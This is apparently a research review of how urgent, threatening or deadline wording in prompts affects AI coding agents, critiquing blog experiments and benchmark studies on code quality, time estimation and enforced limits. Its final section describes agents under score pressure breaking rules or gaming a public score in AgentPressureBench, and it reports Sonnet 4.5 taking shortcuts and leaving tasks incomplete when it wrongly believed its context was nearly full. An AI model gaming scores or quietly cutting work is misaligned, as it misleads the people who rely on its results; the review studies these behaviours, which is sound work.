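With ten programs under each prompt, $d$ has to be about 1.25, or 1.3 after a correction for small samples. With four per prompt, as on Opus, it has to be about 2 even before the correction. No comparison in the two posts has close to the roughly 64 programs per prompt needed to detect a gap of half a standard deviation.

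A true gap of 0.93 points would reach a $d$ of 1.25 only if the standard deviation were about 0.75 points or less. If the standard deviation were 1 point, an experiment of this size would detect the gap only about half the time.

The first experiment gives a hint of how much scores vary between runs of the same task and prompt. Seven combinations of task and prompt had two runs each, and the paired scores differ by 0 to 1 point, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the second experiment had the same spread, the parser result would be hard to dismiss as chance, but so would the rate limiter result, because a lead of 0.47 points would also pass the usual 5% test. Together, they would support an effect that changes direction from task to task. However, the true spread may well be larger than 0.5, since subaud chose to review six versions side by side because this spreads the scores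 out, and a large spread would leave little evidence for any effect.

There are also many comparisons to choose from, including 15 with the control on Sonnet alone (five framings on each of three tasks). If no framing had a real effect and the comparisons were independent, a 5% test would still produce at least one false alarm in about 54% of such experiments. One result on the URL shortener may be a false alarm of this kind. The research-spike version beat the control by 0.89 points, nearly as much as the deadline version lost by on the parser, although neither prompt was urgent and one of them told the agent that there would be no users. subaud also increased the number of parser runs from six to ten, and looking at results before deciding to collect more makes false alarms more likely. The Opus runs are less open to this objection, because subaud describes them as a check on a single task.

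Comparing the control and deadline versions within each reviewing session could remove some of this uncertainty without new runs. The reviewer scored all six versions together, so a strict session would lower both scores alike, and the comparison would cancel that out. If the control had won nine of the ten parser sessions, for example, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. subaud hasn't published the scores for individual sessions.

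Each session had only one reviewer, which was also a language model with the weaknesses already described. It could not see the names of the framings, but subaud doesn't mention removing code comments that might reveal them. *Open benchmark* (2026), another developer project from the same month, was more careful. It compared setups of Claude Code by giving every set of changes a code name, removing the agents' plan files and having three models from different companies score the result. It also published a 95% interval for each average, which shows how large a difference between two setups has to be to be meaningful.

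### Where the second post disagrees with its tables

Several statements in the follow-up post do not match its own numbers:

- The text says that three of the four anti-urgency framings beat the control on the parser with Sonnet. In the ten-run table only time abundance does, and a separate table of differences shows none.
- That table of differences uses an older set of six runs, in which the control scored 7.54 and not 7.60.
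- The stated design is eight runs per framing and task, or 144 Sonnet programs. The tables give ten runs for the parser and 29 per framing overall, which makes 174. The averages themselves fit nine runs for the URL shortener and ten for each of the other tasks.
- The control supposedly scored lowest on the rate limiter. Backdated was slightly lower, at 7.72.
- subaud writes that switching to Opus mattered more than the framing. In the main table the switch adds between 0.16 and 0.65 points on the parser, while the deadline costs more than 0.9 on either model.

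These look like leftovers from drafts written while the data were still coming in, and they don't change the scores. But they undermine one of the main findings, that anti-urgency wording helps Sonnet but not Opus. In the ten-run table, three of the four anti-urgency framings scored below the control on Sonnet too. The difference between the models comes from the time abundance framing, which scored 0.18 points above the control on Sonnet and 0.31 below it on Opus. The claim that framing matters less on Opus also has little support, because the deadline gap was nearly the same on both models.

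### Records and related tests

The publishing platform Ghost lists Court Schuett as the creator of the subaud blog. Neither post links to the full specifications, the programs or the reviews, though another subaud post, *Building a Harness for... Myself*, links to a public code repository. Without the specifications, nobody else can check whether continuation lines or `peek()` were required. Subaud's list of posts, which runs to the end of May 2026, shows no further work on urgency. Nobody else seems to have published a repeat of either experiment.

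The closest test by other researchers is too different to count as a replication. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) asked five OpenAI models to write short Python functions, without an agent that could run and revise the code. Their milder "urgency" prompt stresses importance and asks for thoroughness, and the stronger one describes a system outage and threatens job loss.

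A small experiment on token budgets, *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, is a closer comparison because it also used a stated limit that nothing enforced. The experimenter told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had about 500 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) left for its answer and should be efficient, when it actually had plenty of room. Four of the five tasks involved code. All 50 answers passed the correctness checks, as did all the answers given without the warning. On a task that asked for a plan followed by code, the plan became about 35% shorter relative to the code.

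That is mild evidence against the idea that any stated shortage makes the model's work worse. But the checks only looked for required patterns in the answers, so they could have missed the kind of fault that separated subaud's parsers. The model can also use a token budget to plan the length of its answer, while a demo tomorrow morning gives it no comparable limit to plan around.

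## Urgent and threatening prompts in code benchmarks

The Claude Code experiments put a real deadline in the prompt but produced few programs. Larger studies of prompt wording, one covering about 180,000 pieces of code, test threats, high stakes and emotional wording, but none tests a deadline on its own. Their results are mixed. In one study a threat lowered correctness on programming puzzles, while in another, models scored slightly higher when the prompt described an outage and a possible job loss.

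### A threat with no deadline

Deaconu and colleagues based their prompts on research into how people persuade one another at work. Organisational psychologists have sorted persuasion into tactics, including flattery, offers of exchange and pressure, and built a questionnaire that lists four typical behaviours for each. The team wrote one short text for each of seven tactics, covering all four of its behaviours, and added a second version of the Pressure text. They placed each of the eight texts in front of the same coding problems and compared the results with those of a neutral request.

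The Pressure text is a threat that never mentions time. It opens with "I am not asking you" and demands work done "properly to the highest possible standard". In the first version the user watches the model work, and in the second the user reviews the result afterwards. The researchers advise avoiding "coercive or urgent language", but neither version gives the model a reason to hurry, so the experiment supports only the advice about coercive language.

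The threatening prompt includes a demand for the highest standard, while the control contains no request for quality, so any bias from this difference should favor the threatening prompt. In subaud's experiments, only the control included a request for quality, which may have exaggerated the harm from the deadline prompt.

The study used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They were three versions of Meta's Llama, Qwen 3 32B and a Llama model retrained on the output of DeepSeek R1. The models answered 1,055 puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition-style programming problems. Four models answered every puzzle three times under each framing. The retrained Llama, which reasons at length and costs more to run, answered once per framing. This produced about 123,000 programs, but the statistical analysis used only the first run, or roughly 47,000. The stated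 reason was that results differed little between runs, by an average of 1.23% across the study's measures.

The neutral prompt produced more correct programs than the Pressure prompt (p = 0.002) or its second version (p = 0.03). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the framing had no effect. The effect size $d$ was at most 0.25.

Deaconu and colleagues report no pass rates for the individual framings, so it is hard to tell how many extra failures that means. If a model solves about half the puzzles, a $d$ of 0.25 is a gap of about 12 percentage points. The average gap can hardly be that large, because with about 5,000 programs per framing, a 12-point difference would give a p-value far below 0.002. A p-value of about 0.002 fits an average gap of a few points, so the 0.25 more likely describes one model or one level of difficulty.

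Pressure also increased the number of low-severity security warnings from Bandit, a program that scans Python code for risky patterns (p < 0.001, $d$ up to 0.30). One of Bandit's low-severity rules flags every `assert` statement, which programmers often use for tests and sanity checks, so some of the extra warnings could come from extra checking. The researchers don't break the warnings down by rule, so it is unclear whether the code became less safe.

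On LiveCodeBench, the framing had no overall effect on the length or complexity of the programs, or on an index of how easy they would be to maintain. But programs written under Pressure contained fewer comments than those written under the neutral prompt.

### Comments, error handling and a faulty example

It is hard to measure automatically whether a comment is useful or a program handles errors, so two of the researchers read and labelled 350 of the LiveCodeBench answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced each one. They refined their labels over four practice rounds, until their agreement reached 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

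Error handling is the closest this study comes to measuring whether models cut corners. Programs more often handled errors when the prompt cited official policy or flattered the model. Good comments were more common after the policy prompt and after an offer to credit the model for its work. The researchers report no loss of error handling under Pressure, but they found that models more often got stuck repeating themselves under Pressure and under the prompt that gave logical reasons for the task.

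These patterns are weak evidence. The 350 answers are split across nine framings, about 39 each on average, so a rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The sample also came from the top and bottom 5% of answers on four measures, so it leaves out typical programs. Competition puzzles also normally guarantee valid input, so a program that doesn't check its input may not have left out anything the task required.

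Deaconu and colleagues also print two answers from Llama 3.1 to show the damage a threat can do. The task is to remove words on a given list from a string, leaving as few characters as possible. The researchers describe the neutral answer as correct and the Pressure answer as wrong, but both programs are wrong as printed.

The neutral program considers leaving a character unused only if it has not found a listed word ending there. Given the string "abcd" and the words "cd" and "abc", in that order, it removes "cd" and reports two characters left. The right answer is one, because removing "abc" leaves only "d". The Pressure program gets this case right but fails on an easier one. Given the string "abc" and the single word "abc", it reports three characters left instead of none.

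The program written for the neutral prompt documents its inputs and result, while the other has only a single comment. The pair doesn't show a threat turning correct code into incorrect code, but the statistical results don't depend on this example, since the benchmark's tests graded the programs.

### The same prompts on real software issues

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues from open-source projects, the framing had no detectable effect on correctness (p = 0.45). The team used 485 of the 500 issues and collected about 57,000 patches. They adapted the prompts slightly, turning one into a high-stakes prompt that called the task critical to the system's stability.

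Among patches that passed the tests, those written under the Pressure framing were longer than those written under the neutral prompt (p = 0.0025, $d$ = 0.21). This is a single difference picked out of a larger set, and the test across all nine framings found no significant effect on length (p = 0.13). Still, if the threat had made models skip work, their patches would more likely have been shorter.

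The result on correctness offers limited reassurance, because the models had to write each patch in a single answer and many of them failed at a basic level. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, produced valid Python only 28% of the time, and the DeepSeek model, which did best, managed 57%. When a model fails most tasks under any prompt, a threat can't make its results much worse.

The results also varied far more between runs than on LiveCodeBench, by 26.56% on average across the measures. The analysis again used only the first run, although the team had three runs for four of the models. It could easily have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

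### Higher scores with an outage in the prompt

Jadhav and colleagues found a small change in the opposite direction. They tested five OpenAI models on HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions with about 764 tests each. The prompts varied in the required output format (none, JSON or XML), the role given to the model (none, developer or senior Python expert) and the urgency (three levels). Each model answered every problem once under each of the 27 combinations, for a total of 22,140 answers.

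The "moderate" urgency level asks for thoroughness, much like "Build it well" in subaud's control. The "extreme" level mentions an outage, which implies that time is short but also raises the stakes, and job loss, which adds a threat. A change in the score could come from the time pressure, the stakes, or the threat.

The table shows the average pass@1 of the four standard models. Each figure averages over all nine combinations of format and role.

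| Model | No urgency | Moderate | Extreme | Change from none to extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.6 | 78.7 | 80.2 | +3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 86.2 | 83.5 | +2.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.7 | 87.5 | 89.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 89.1 | +0.4 |

All four models scored higher with extreme urgency than with none. The gain was about six of the 164 problems for GPT-4o-mini and less than one for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o did best at the moderate level, so asking for thoroughness may have helped it more than describing a crisis. The two newer models changed least, but they had less room to improve because they already solved nearly 88% of the problems or more.

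Jadhav and colleagues report no significance test for these averages, so the smallest gains could well be due to chance. The researchers point out that the urgent prompts were also longer, and prompt length may have its own effect. Even so, the table contains no evidence that this kind of urgency lowers correctness on short functions.

### Working through an interaction

The study's main claim is that instructions which are harmless on their own can cause large losses together. To measure this, the researchers add up the separate effects of the format, the role and the urgency text, and compare the total with the score for all three combined.

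For GPT-4o-mini, the plain prompt scored 73.8%. Asking for JSON added 5.5 points, the expert role took away 2.4 and extreme urgency added 9.1. If these effects simply added up, the combined prompt would score

$$73.8 + 5.5 - 2.4 + 9.1 = 86.0$$

The measured score was 75.6%, so the interaction is

$$75.6 - 86.0 = -10.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

The combined prompt scored 75.6%, which is three problems better than the plain prompt's 73.8%. The −10.4 points mean that most of the gains seen separately did not appear when the elements were combined. On GPT-4o-mini, all four prompts that combined a format, a role and extreme urgency scored above the plain prompt. On GPT-4o, three scored above it and one matched it.

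The largest interaction, −12.2 points, came from combining JSON, the expert role and moderate urgency on GPT-4o-mini. That prompt scored 73.2% and solved one problem fewer than the plain prompt. It scored significantly lower than extreme urgency alone, which reached 82.9% (p = 0.004). But the researchers chose these two prompts after seeing the results, as the worst with three added instructions and the best with one, which makes a small p-value more likely. The difference from the JSON prompt alone, which scored 79.3%, was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.076).

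The interaction also doesn't show that urgency is the cause. In standard usage, a three-way interaction is what remains after subtracting the effect of each pair of factors. Jadhav and colleagues subtract only the individual effects, so the whole −10.4 could come from a clash between two of the three instructions, such as JSON and the expert role. One set of GPT-4o scores is even evidence against urgency as the cause. With JSON and the plain developer role, the model scored 84.8% with moderate urgency, 79.3% with extreme urgency and 75.0% without urgency, its lowest score under any of the 27 prompts.

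The calculation depends heavily on the plain prompt. Each separate effect is a score minus the plain prompt's score, so the prediction equals the sum of the three separate scores minus twice the plain score:

$$79.3 + 71.4 + 82.9 - 2 \times 73.8 = 86.0$$

If the plain score is one point too low by accident, the prediction is two points too high. With a plain score of 77%, for example, the predicted score would fall to 79.6% and the interaction would shrink from −10.4 to −4.0.

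### The odd baseline of o3-mini

The scores of o3-mini, a model that reasons in hidden text before it answers, give reason to suspect an accident of this kind. It scored only 59.8% with the plain prompt and between 77% and 92% with the others. When the prompt required JSON or XML, it averaged about 88%.

Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a required format gives the model a template that complements its hidden reasoning. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the effects of the role and the urgency text, which set no format. They report that each of the three factors alone had an effect of 20 to 30 points. A gain of 20 points means about 33 more solved problems, and it is hard to see how telling the model that it is a developer could improve its programming ability that much.

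A simpler explanation would be that the software misread the replies. It had to extract each program from the model's reply before testing it. When no reply format was required, the software looked for a marked code block and then for a function definition, which it recognised by its indentation. If o3-mini often replied to the plain prompt with only the body of the function, for example, the software might have tested an incomplete program. Adding a role or urgency text to the prompt could have changed the reply's layout and avoided the problem.

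Faults in this step can have large effects. The researchers mention that one mistake in handling line breaks inside JSON brings the pass rate close to zero unless the software corrects for it. Chance is an unlikely cause. o3-mini's answers involved some randomness, but with 164 problems the standard error of a single score is only about 4 points. The model could also have reached its 4,096-token limit while reasoning, but this should have affected the other prompts too.

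The extraction problem is still a guess, but the researchers could check it by looking for working code among the 66 failures under the plain prompt, because their software recorded how it extracted each program.

The interaction analysis sensibly excludes o3-mini, but the same software read the other models' replies. If it also missed some correct programs from GPT-4o-mini under the plain prompt, the 9.1-point gain from extreme urgency and the predicted score of 86.0% are both too high. Extreme urgency adds an average of only about 2.9 points across the other eight combinations of format and role, and this is the safer estimate because it doesn't depend on the plain prompt.

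### Requests in a stressed or anxious voice

Stress can also affect the wording of the whole request. In *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite the 164 problems of HumanEval, the benchmark that HumanEval+ extends, as programmers in different moods might phrase them. The eight moods included stressed, anxious, frustrated, calm, focused and confident. The rewrites also varied in personality, for example between a junior developer and a senior architect. They were meant to keep the task the same.

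Each problem had 90 rewrites, 30 at each of three strengths. The team tested 14 open models and collected 16 answers to every prompt. Pass rates differed from those for the original wording by about 8 percentage points on average.

That is an average of absolute differences, so a gain of 8 points and a loss of 8 points count the same, and the average doesn't show that emotional wording makes code worse. Part of the average is also due to chance. If a model solves a problem half the time, its pass rate over 16 answers has a standard error of 12.5 points, and ignoring the sign stops these random differences from cancelling out.

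The strength of the rewriting made almost no difference. The average shift was 7.8 points for light rewrites, 8.2 for moderate ones and 7.8 for strong ones. If the emotional wording were the main cause, stronger rewrites should have had a larger effect. Ma and colleagues also had no emotionally neutral rewrite as a control, so the effect of a mood can't be separated from the effect of rewording. A comparison of stressed and calm rewrites would be more useful, but they don't report pass rates for each mood.

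The researchers report that negative, agitated wording made some models, especially those from the Qwen family, worse at estimating whether their code was right. They compared the probability a model assigned to its own program with how often such programs passed. That probability is not a statement to the user, so the result doesn't show whether a stressed request makes a model less honest about its work.

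### What single answers leave out

In all three studies, a model had to write its code in one attempt, without running tests or seeing the rest of a project. An agent can do both, so pressure could also lead it to skip the tests or not read the rest of the project. But an agent has chances to recover as well. If a threat leads to a faulty first draft, the agent may find the fault when it runs the tests. It is therefore unclear whether agents would be more or less sensitive to such wording than the models in these studies.

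Like any pass@1 figure, the scores also show only whether code passes the benchmark's tests. Even HumanEval+, which runs hundreds of tests per function, doesn't check whether the model wrote its own tests or handled errors in cases the benchmark doesn't cover, so an urgent prompt could make code less reliable without changing the score.

Another limitation is the age of the models. Deaconu and colleagues and Jadhav and colleagues tested models released in 2024 or the first half of 2025, and the study of moods included some older ones. In the table above, the newer OpenAI models responded less to urgency than the older ones, but two model families are too few to establish a trend.

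### Threats and casual wording with agents

*Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026), a small study, did test a threat on an agent, using Claude Sonnet 4 and nine debugging tasks from a working program of about 3,000 lines. The threatening prompt included "Passive = fired", "Deliver excellence or be replaced" and an instruction to exhaust all options, but no deadline. Like the Pressure prompt, it therefore combined a threat with a demand for quality. The agent worked through all nine tasks five times under each prompt.

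With the threat, the agent averaged 30.8 investigation steps per run, compared with 27.6 without it. It found 42.4 problems that the tasks hadn't mentioned, compared with 38.6. WUJI found neither difference significant and concludes that fear has no effect on AI agents.

The experiment can't support that conclusion. The statistical test compared five pairs of runs, so the smallest p-value it could produce was 0.0625, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold even if the threatening prompt had done better in every pair. The measured differences slightly favour the threatening prompt, but they are small compared with the variation between runs.

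WUJI also created the competing prompt, which expresses trust in the agent and did better in the study. That prompt includes a five-step debugging method, so its advantage may come from the method rather than the trust. The counts are also questionable. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the agent with the trust prompt is listed as finding 51 hidden problems but only 33 problems in total, although the total should include the hidden ones. The study counts problems found and doesn't measure the quality of the code the agent wrote.

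In *RealSWE*, a larger study of more recent models, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) varied both the style of a request and the information in it. To test style alone, they rewrote 381 tasks from two versions of SWE-bench in the casual tone people use with coding agents, without removing any information. Four models from the DeepSeek V4 and MiMo V2.5 families, working as agents, attempted the original and casual versions, with up to 100 steps per task and three runs of each.

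The casual tone made no significant difference in any of eight comparisons, which covered bug fixes and new features on each of four models. On average, the success rate stayed the same for bug fixes and fell by 1.8 points for new features. The test could have missed a drop of a few points but probably not a large effect, since it detected losses of 7 to 9 points when the researchers removed information from the requests. This is some reason to doubt that current agents react strongly to wording in general, although a casual request contains neither a deadline nor a threat. The study did not include the strongest models of 2026.

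The content of the request mattered more. When Kim and colleagues removed the description of how the program should behave after a bug fix, the success rate fell by 8.0 points on average, and the drop was significant for all four models. For new features, leaving out the reason for the request lowered the success rate by 3.4 points on average. Of 718 real requests to coding agents, 88% lacked such information and contained only a statement of the problem, with at most some incidental details such as a link or a date.

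The researchers didn't examine whether people write shorter requests when they are in a hurry. If they do, an urgent request could lead to worse code even if the agent ignored the urgency, because the developer would have left out information the agent needed.

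## Whether an agent can tell how much time it has

A deadline justifies leaving work out only if the agent can't finish the whole job in time. To judge that, the agent needs to know how long the job will take, how much time has passed and when the deadline is. Models are poor at estimating how long a job will take, although the newest ones do better. They also need a clock, or other evidence of the time, to tell accurately how much time has passed.

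### What a model can know about time

A language model produces text one token at a time, and nothing in that process measures seconds. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), a model can draw on training data about how long tasks take people, and on the current time if the prompt includes it, but it has no access to its own speed or to the time since it began to answer. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer, but the text available to the model is identical in both cases.

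The length of a text is a rough substitute for a clock. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* found that models can use it to judge which of two conversations took longer. Tools weaken this link. As *Timely Machine* (2026) points out, the total time of an agent's run includes both the time to generate text and the time its tools take at each step $i$:

$$t_{\text{total}} = \sum_i \left(t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}\right)$$

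A set of tests can run for ten minutes and return one line of text.

Tool output can also supply the missing information, since test reports often include durations and file listings include dates. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) measured how much agents rely on such time cues by asking three agents how long their finished runs had taken. With the cues available, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed all timestamps and other time cues, its error rose to a factor of 5.4, while the errors of OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rose to about 2.6. Most of the error for the two OpenAI models came from short question-answering tasks. Without those tasks, all three models were typically within a factor of 2.

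An agent given a verbal deadline such as "the demo is tomorrow morning" may have to look up the current time to know how long it has. An enforced limit can come with a countdown. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents can query the minutes left in their time budget, and the harness stops the run when time runs out.

### Half an hour for a two-minute job

In the first Claude Code experiment, subaud asked every agent for a time estimate before it started. The last two columns show the estimate divided by the actual running time.

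| Task | Prompt | Estimate | Run 1 | Run 2 | Ratio, run 1 | Ratio, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL shortener | Control | 25–30 min | 110 s | 63 s | 14–16 | 24–29 |
| URL shortener | Deadline | 25–30 min | 85 s | 300 s | 18–21 | 5–6 |
| Markdown parser | Control | 25–35 min | 103 s | 384 s | 15–20 | 4–5 |
| Markdown parser | Deadline | 25–35 min | 103 s | 720 s | 15–20 | 2–3 |
| Rate limiter | Control | 35–45 min | 164 s | 240 s | 13–16 | 9–11 |
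| Rate limiter | Deadline | 25–30 min | 88 s | 420 s | 17–20 | about 4 |

According to the post, every estimate was 5 to 20 times too high. That roughly fits the first run, but in the second the ratio of estimated to actual time ranges from about 2 to nearly 30. Four of the 12 ratios, calculated from the midpoint of each estimate, fall outside the claimed range.

subaud argues that with estimates this bad, Claude can't know whether a deadline is tight. That is true in general, but it doesn't explain worse code in this experiment. Even a 45-minute job fits easily before a demo the next morning. The error would matter more with a deadline 20 minutes away. An agent that expects a two-minute job to take half an hour might then drop features it had ample time to build.

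The agents with a deadline weren't consistently faster either. In the first run, they took 276 seconds in total to write the three programs, compared with 377 for the controls. In the second, they took 1,440 seconds, compared with 687, and were slower on every task. The parser that subaud faults for a missing feature took 12 minutes, the longest of all. So spending less time can't explain the lower scores in that run. An agent's running time is only a crude measure of effort, though, because it includes delays from slow tools and busy servers.

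*Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency* reports a second experiment in which agents with the deadline prompt gave time estimates of 8 to 15 minutes, while those told to take days estimated 25 to 45 minutes. Both groups took around 100 to 200 seconds, so the wording changed the estimates but hardly changed the running time. The post gives no estimates for the control prompt. The effect also looks less reliable given the first experiment, where a stronger deadline prompt led to a lower estimate than the control on only one of three tasks.

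### Estimates in larger studies

Garikaparthi tested four models on 68 tasks, from a "hello world" program to a regular-expression engine, in four experiments. In the first, each model estimated how long a task would take and then did it. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The abstract reports overestimates of 4 to 7 times, but that range applies only to these two models. The two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated more often than they overestimated, and their estimates had no significant relation to the actual times.

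GPT-5's estimates were closer to the actual duration when it reasoned for longer. The median ratio of estimated to actual duration was 7.8 at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes this to the work itself taking longer, which brought it closer to the human timescale of the estimates.

In the second experiment, models had to say which of two tasks would take longer. They were nearly always right on randomly chosen pairs, in which one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi then put together 26 harder pairs, including 11 in which the task labelled more difficult was faster. For example, writing a cache took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled easier took 10.1. GPT-5 got only 2 of these 11 right. A model guessing at random would get 2 or fewer right about 3% of the time. The other three models scored between 45% and 55%.

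Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by apparent difficulty. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. If all four models were guessing, at least one would do this badly about 12% of the time. Several pairs were close to ties, including one of 8.3 against 8.4 seconds. In another, the "harder" task was meant to be faster but is listed as slower (3.85 seconds against 3.72). For planning a coding job, the good results on random pairs probably matter more.

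In the third experiment, the models finished tasks and then estimated how long they had taken, without any timestamps. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19.

The fourth used agents with tools on six jobs, such as building a web page or a set of tests. GPT-5 finished each job in 41 to 75 seconds, after overestimating the time by a factor of 6 to 26. GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret because four of its six runs lasted 609 to 616 seconds, which looks like a time limit of about ten minutes. Before those four runs, it estimated 0.4 to 2 times the actual duration. Afterwards, it estimated that they had taken about 30 seconds or less.

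More recent agents forecast much better. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had Fable 5.1, Sol and Astra forecast how long 222 tasks would take, including coding, computer use and research, and then timed separate runs without a time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three. The median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. On average, forecasts were too high by a factor of about 1.3 for Fable, 1.4 for Astra and 3 for Sol. Longer tasks did get longer forecasts, roughly in proportion to the actual times.

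Individual forecasts were still typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, either too high or too low. Part of the improvement may also have the same cause as GPT-5's at high effort. These agents ran at maximum reasoning on tasks that often took many minutes, so guesses on a human timescale were closer to the actual durations.

### Told how long to work

*AgentTime* also tested whether a stated time changes how long an agent works. The researchers added a sentence to each task asking the agent to work for a full period, such as 5 or 20 minutes, but nothing stopped the agent when the time was up. Asking an agent to use all of its time is almost the reverse of setting a deadline, but the test does show how closely agents follow a number in the prompt.

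Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Given 75 seconds for a chemistry question, Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and answered after 15 minutes. That run used OpenAI's Codex harness instead of Claude Code, but swapping harnesses changed the overall pattern much less than swapping models. The effect of time wording on one model may therefore not hold for another, even in the same harness.

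On most tasks, requesting a shorter working time did not measurably lower the score. The score was the same at the shortest and longest requests on nearly two-thirds of tasks. For Astra, which did work much longer when asked to, the score rose with the longer request on 23% of tasks and fell on about 13%. Each task was run only once per request, so most of the falls are probably due to chance, and some of the rises must be too. One exception was a computer-use task on which Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

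Astra didn't always use the extra time to work. Among 49 on-time runs on tasks with tools, it was still making progress near the end in 11, rechecked earlier work in 24, and slept until the time was up in 14.

### A countdown against a reminder

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested models under an enforced deadline. Two copies of a model, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate, had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate a job contract, and if time ran out there was no deal. The software timed each message as if it were spoken at 150 words per minute, and the prompt included this rule.

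The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, with 100 negotiations per time limit in each condition.

| What limited the agents and what they saw | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| Time limit, stated once at the start | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Time limit, with the seconds left shown at every turn | 97 of 300 (32%) |
| Time limit, with a reminder at every turn to act with urgency | More than with the countdown (rates shown only in a chart) |
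| Limit of 5 to 9 turns and no clock | 98–100% |

The agents could reach a deal quickly, and did so 99% of the time when they had only five turns. But agents that were told the time limit once exchanged 6.7 messages on average and almost never reached a deal.

The urgency reminder contained no information about the time left, yet it changed behaviour more than an exact countdown did. The difference was significant across all three time limits combined and at 360 seconds. But the reminder, "Deadline approaching-act with urgency", also includes an order to act, which the countdown doesn't, so the result doesn't show what a statement about time alone would do. The first condition is the closest match to a developer mentioning a demo at the start of a session, and in that condition the model hardly adapted to the deadline.

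In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tested two more versions, each with its own new control and countdown groups of 300 negotiations. Repeating the total time limit at every turn raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 2.3% to 6.7%, compared with 23.0% for the countdown. Telling the model to work out the elapsed time before each move raised the rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, compared with 23.7% for that batch's countdown. The model could evidently track time when the prompt gave it a rule for converting words into seconds, but it rarely acted on this unless told to.

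The same instruction to track time helped GPT-4.1 less than a countdown did, and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with the instruction than without it (14.3% against 16.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed so few deals under any condition that its results provide little evidence about time. The study also rewards speed in a way that coding doesn't. Accepting a decent offer before time runs out is good negotiating, but a coding agent that is as quick to finish may stop before checking its work.

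### When the shortage is real

Agents tend to overestimate how many minutes they need but underestimate how many tokens or steps. For *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working without a limit, then replayed each run step by step and asked the model how much more it would need. The tasks included software issues from SWE-bench. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that ended in failure, when 60% of the budget was gone, the models still mostly rated the task as achievable.

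This suggests that an agent with a real cap is more likely to reach it partway through a job than to start rushing too early. The study can't confirm this because the models faced no actual shortage while they worked. Also, work left undone because an agent reached its cap doesn't count as cutting corners.

Urgent wording doesn't necessarily help an agent stay within a real limit. *Engagement Process* (2026) paired a 1,000-token budget with a prompt that described time as urgent and asked for an immediate answer. A model whose training hadn't rewarded it for staying within budget was right 78.6% of the time, but it answered correctly within the budget only 28.4% of the time. For a version trained with a longer output limit, the figures were 78.2% and 3.7%.

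The best-known case of an agent finishing early comes from *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it believed its context window was nearly full, even when there was plenty of room. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. An instruction at the start of the prompt wasn't enough to keep the model from finishing early, so Cognition repeated it at the end.

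Another remedy was to use a version of the model with a million-token context window but cap use at 200,000 tokens. According to Cognition, the model then behaved normally. If so, the shortcuts were caused by how much room the model believed it had, since the cap still limited how much it could use. Cognition gives no figures for how often the model took shortcuts or how much this remedy reduced them, and the observation is a year old and covers only one model.

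In the small token-budget experiment described earlier, a false warning caused no such failures in the same model. That experiment used short tasks, while Cognition observed long sessions in which the model kept its own count of the remaining space. The two results are compatible if a shortage the model infers affects its work more than one a user mentions, but neither tests this directly. A direct test would give coding agents the same enforced limit with and without urgent words, following the negotiation study's design.

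## Pressure that leads agents to break rules or game a score

An agent under pressure might do something more serious than write careless code, such as break a rule in its instructions or raise a score without doing the work behind it. Researchers have produced both kinds of behaviour at high rates, including in 30% of all runs in one coding study. In most of these experiments, though, the pressure was a demand for a result that the agent couldn't reach honestly, so they provide little evidence of how an agent responds to a deadline on a task it can finish.

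### Thirty rounds of demands for a higher score

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested how score pressure affects 13 coding agents. Their benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. In each task, the agent improves a program that learns from examples, for instance to predict house prices or recognise dog breeds.

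The program learns from one set of data and receives a public score on another. The correct answers for the public set are in the agent's workspace. A private score on a third, hidden set shows how well the program handles new data. After each round of work, a simulated user reports the public score and demands a better one, by default with messages like "I need another meaningful jump next round!!!" The run ends after 30 rounds, or earlier if the public score is perfect.

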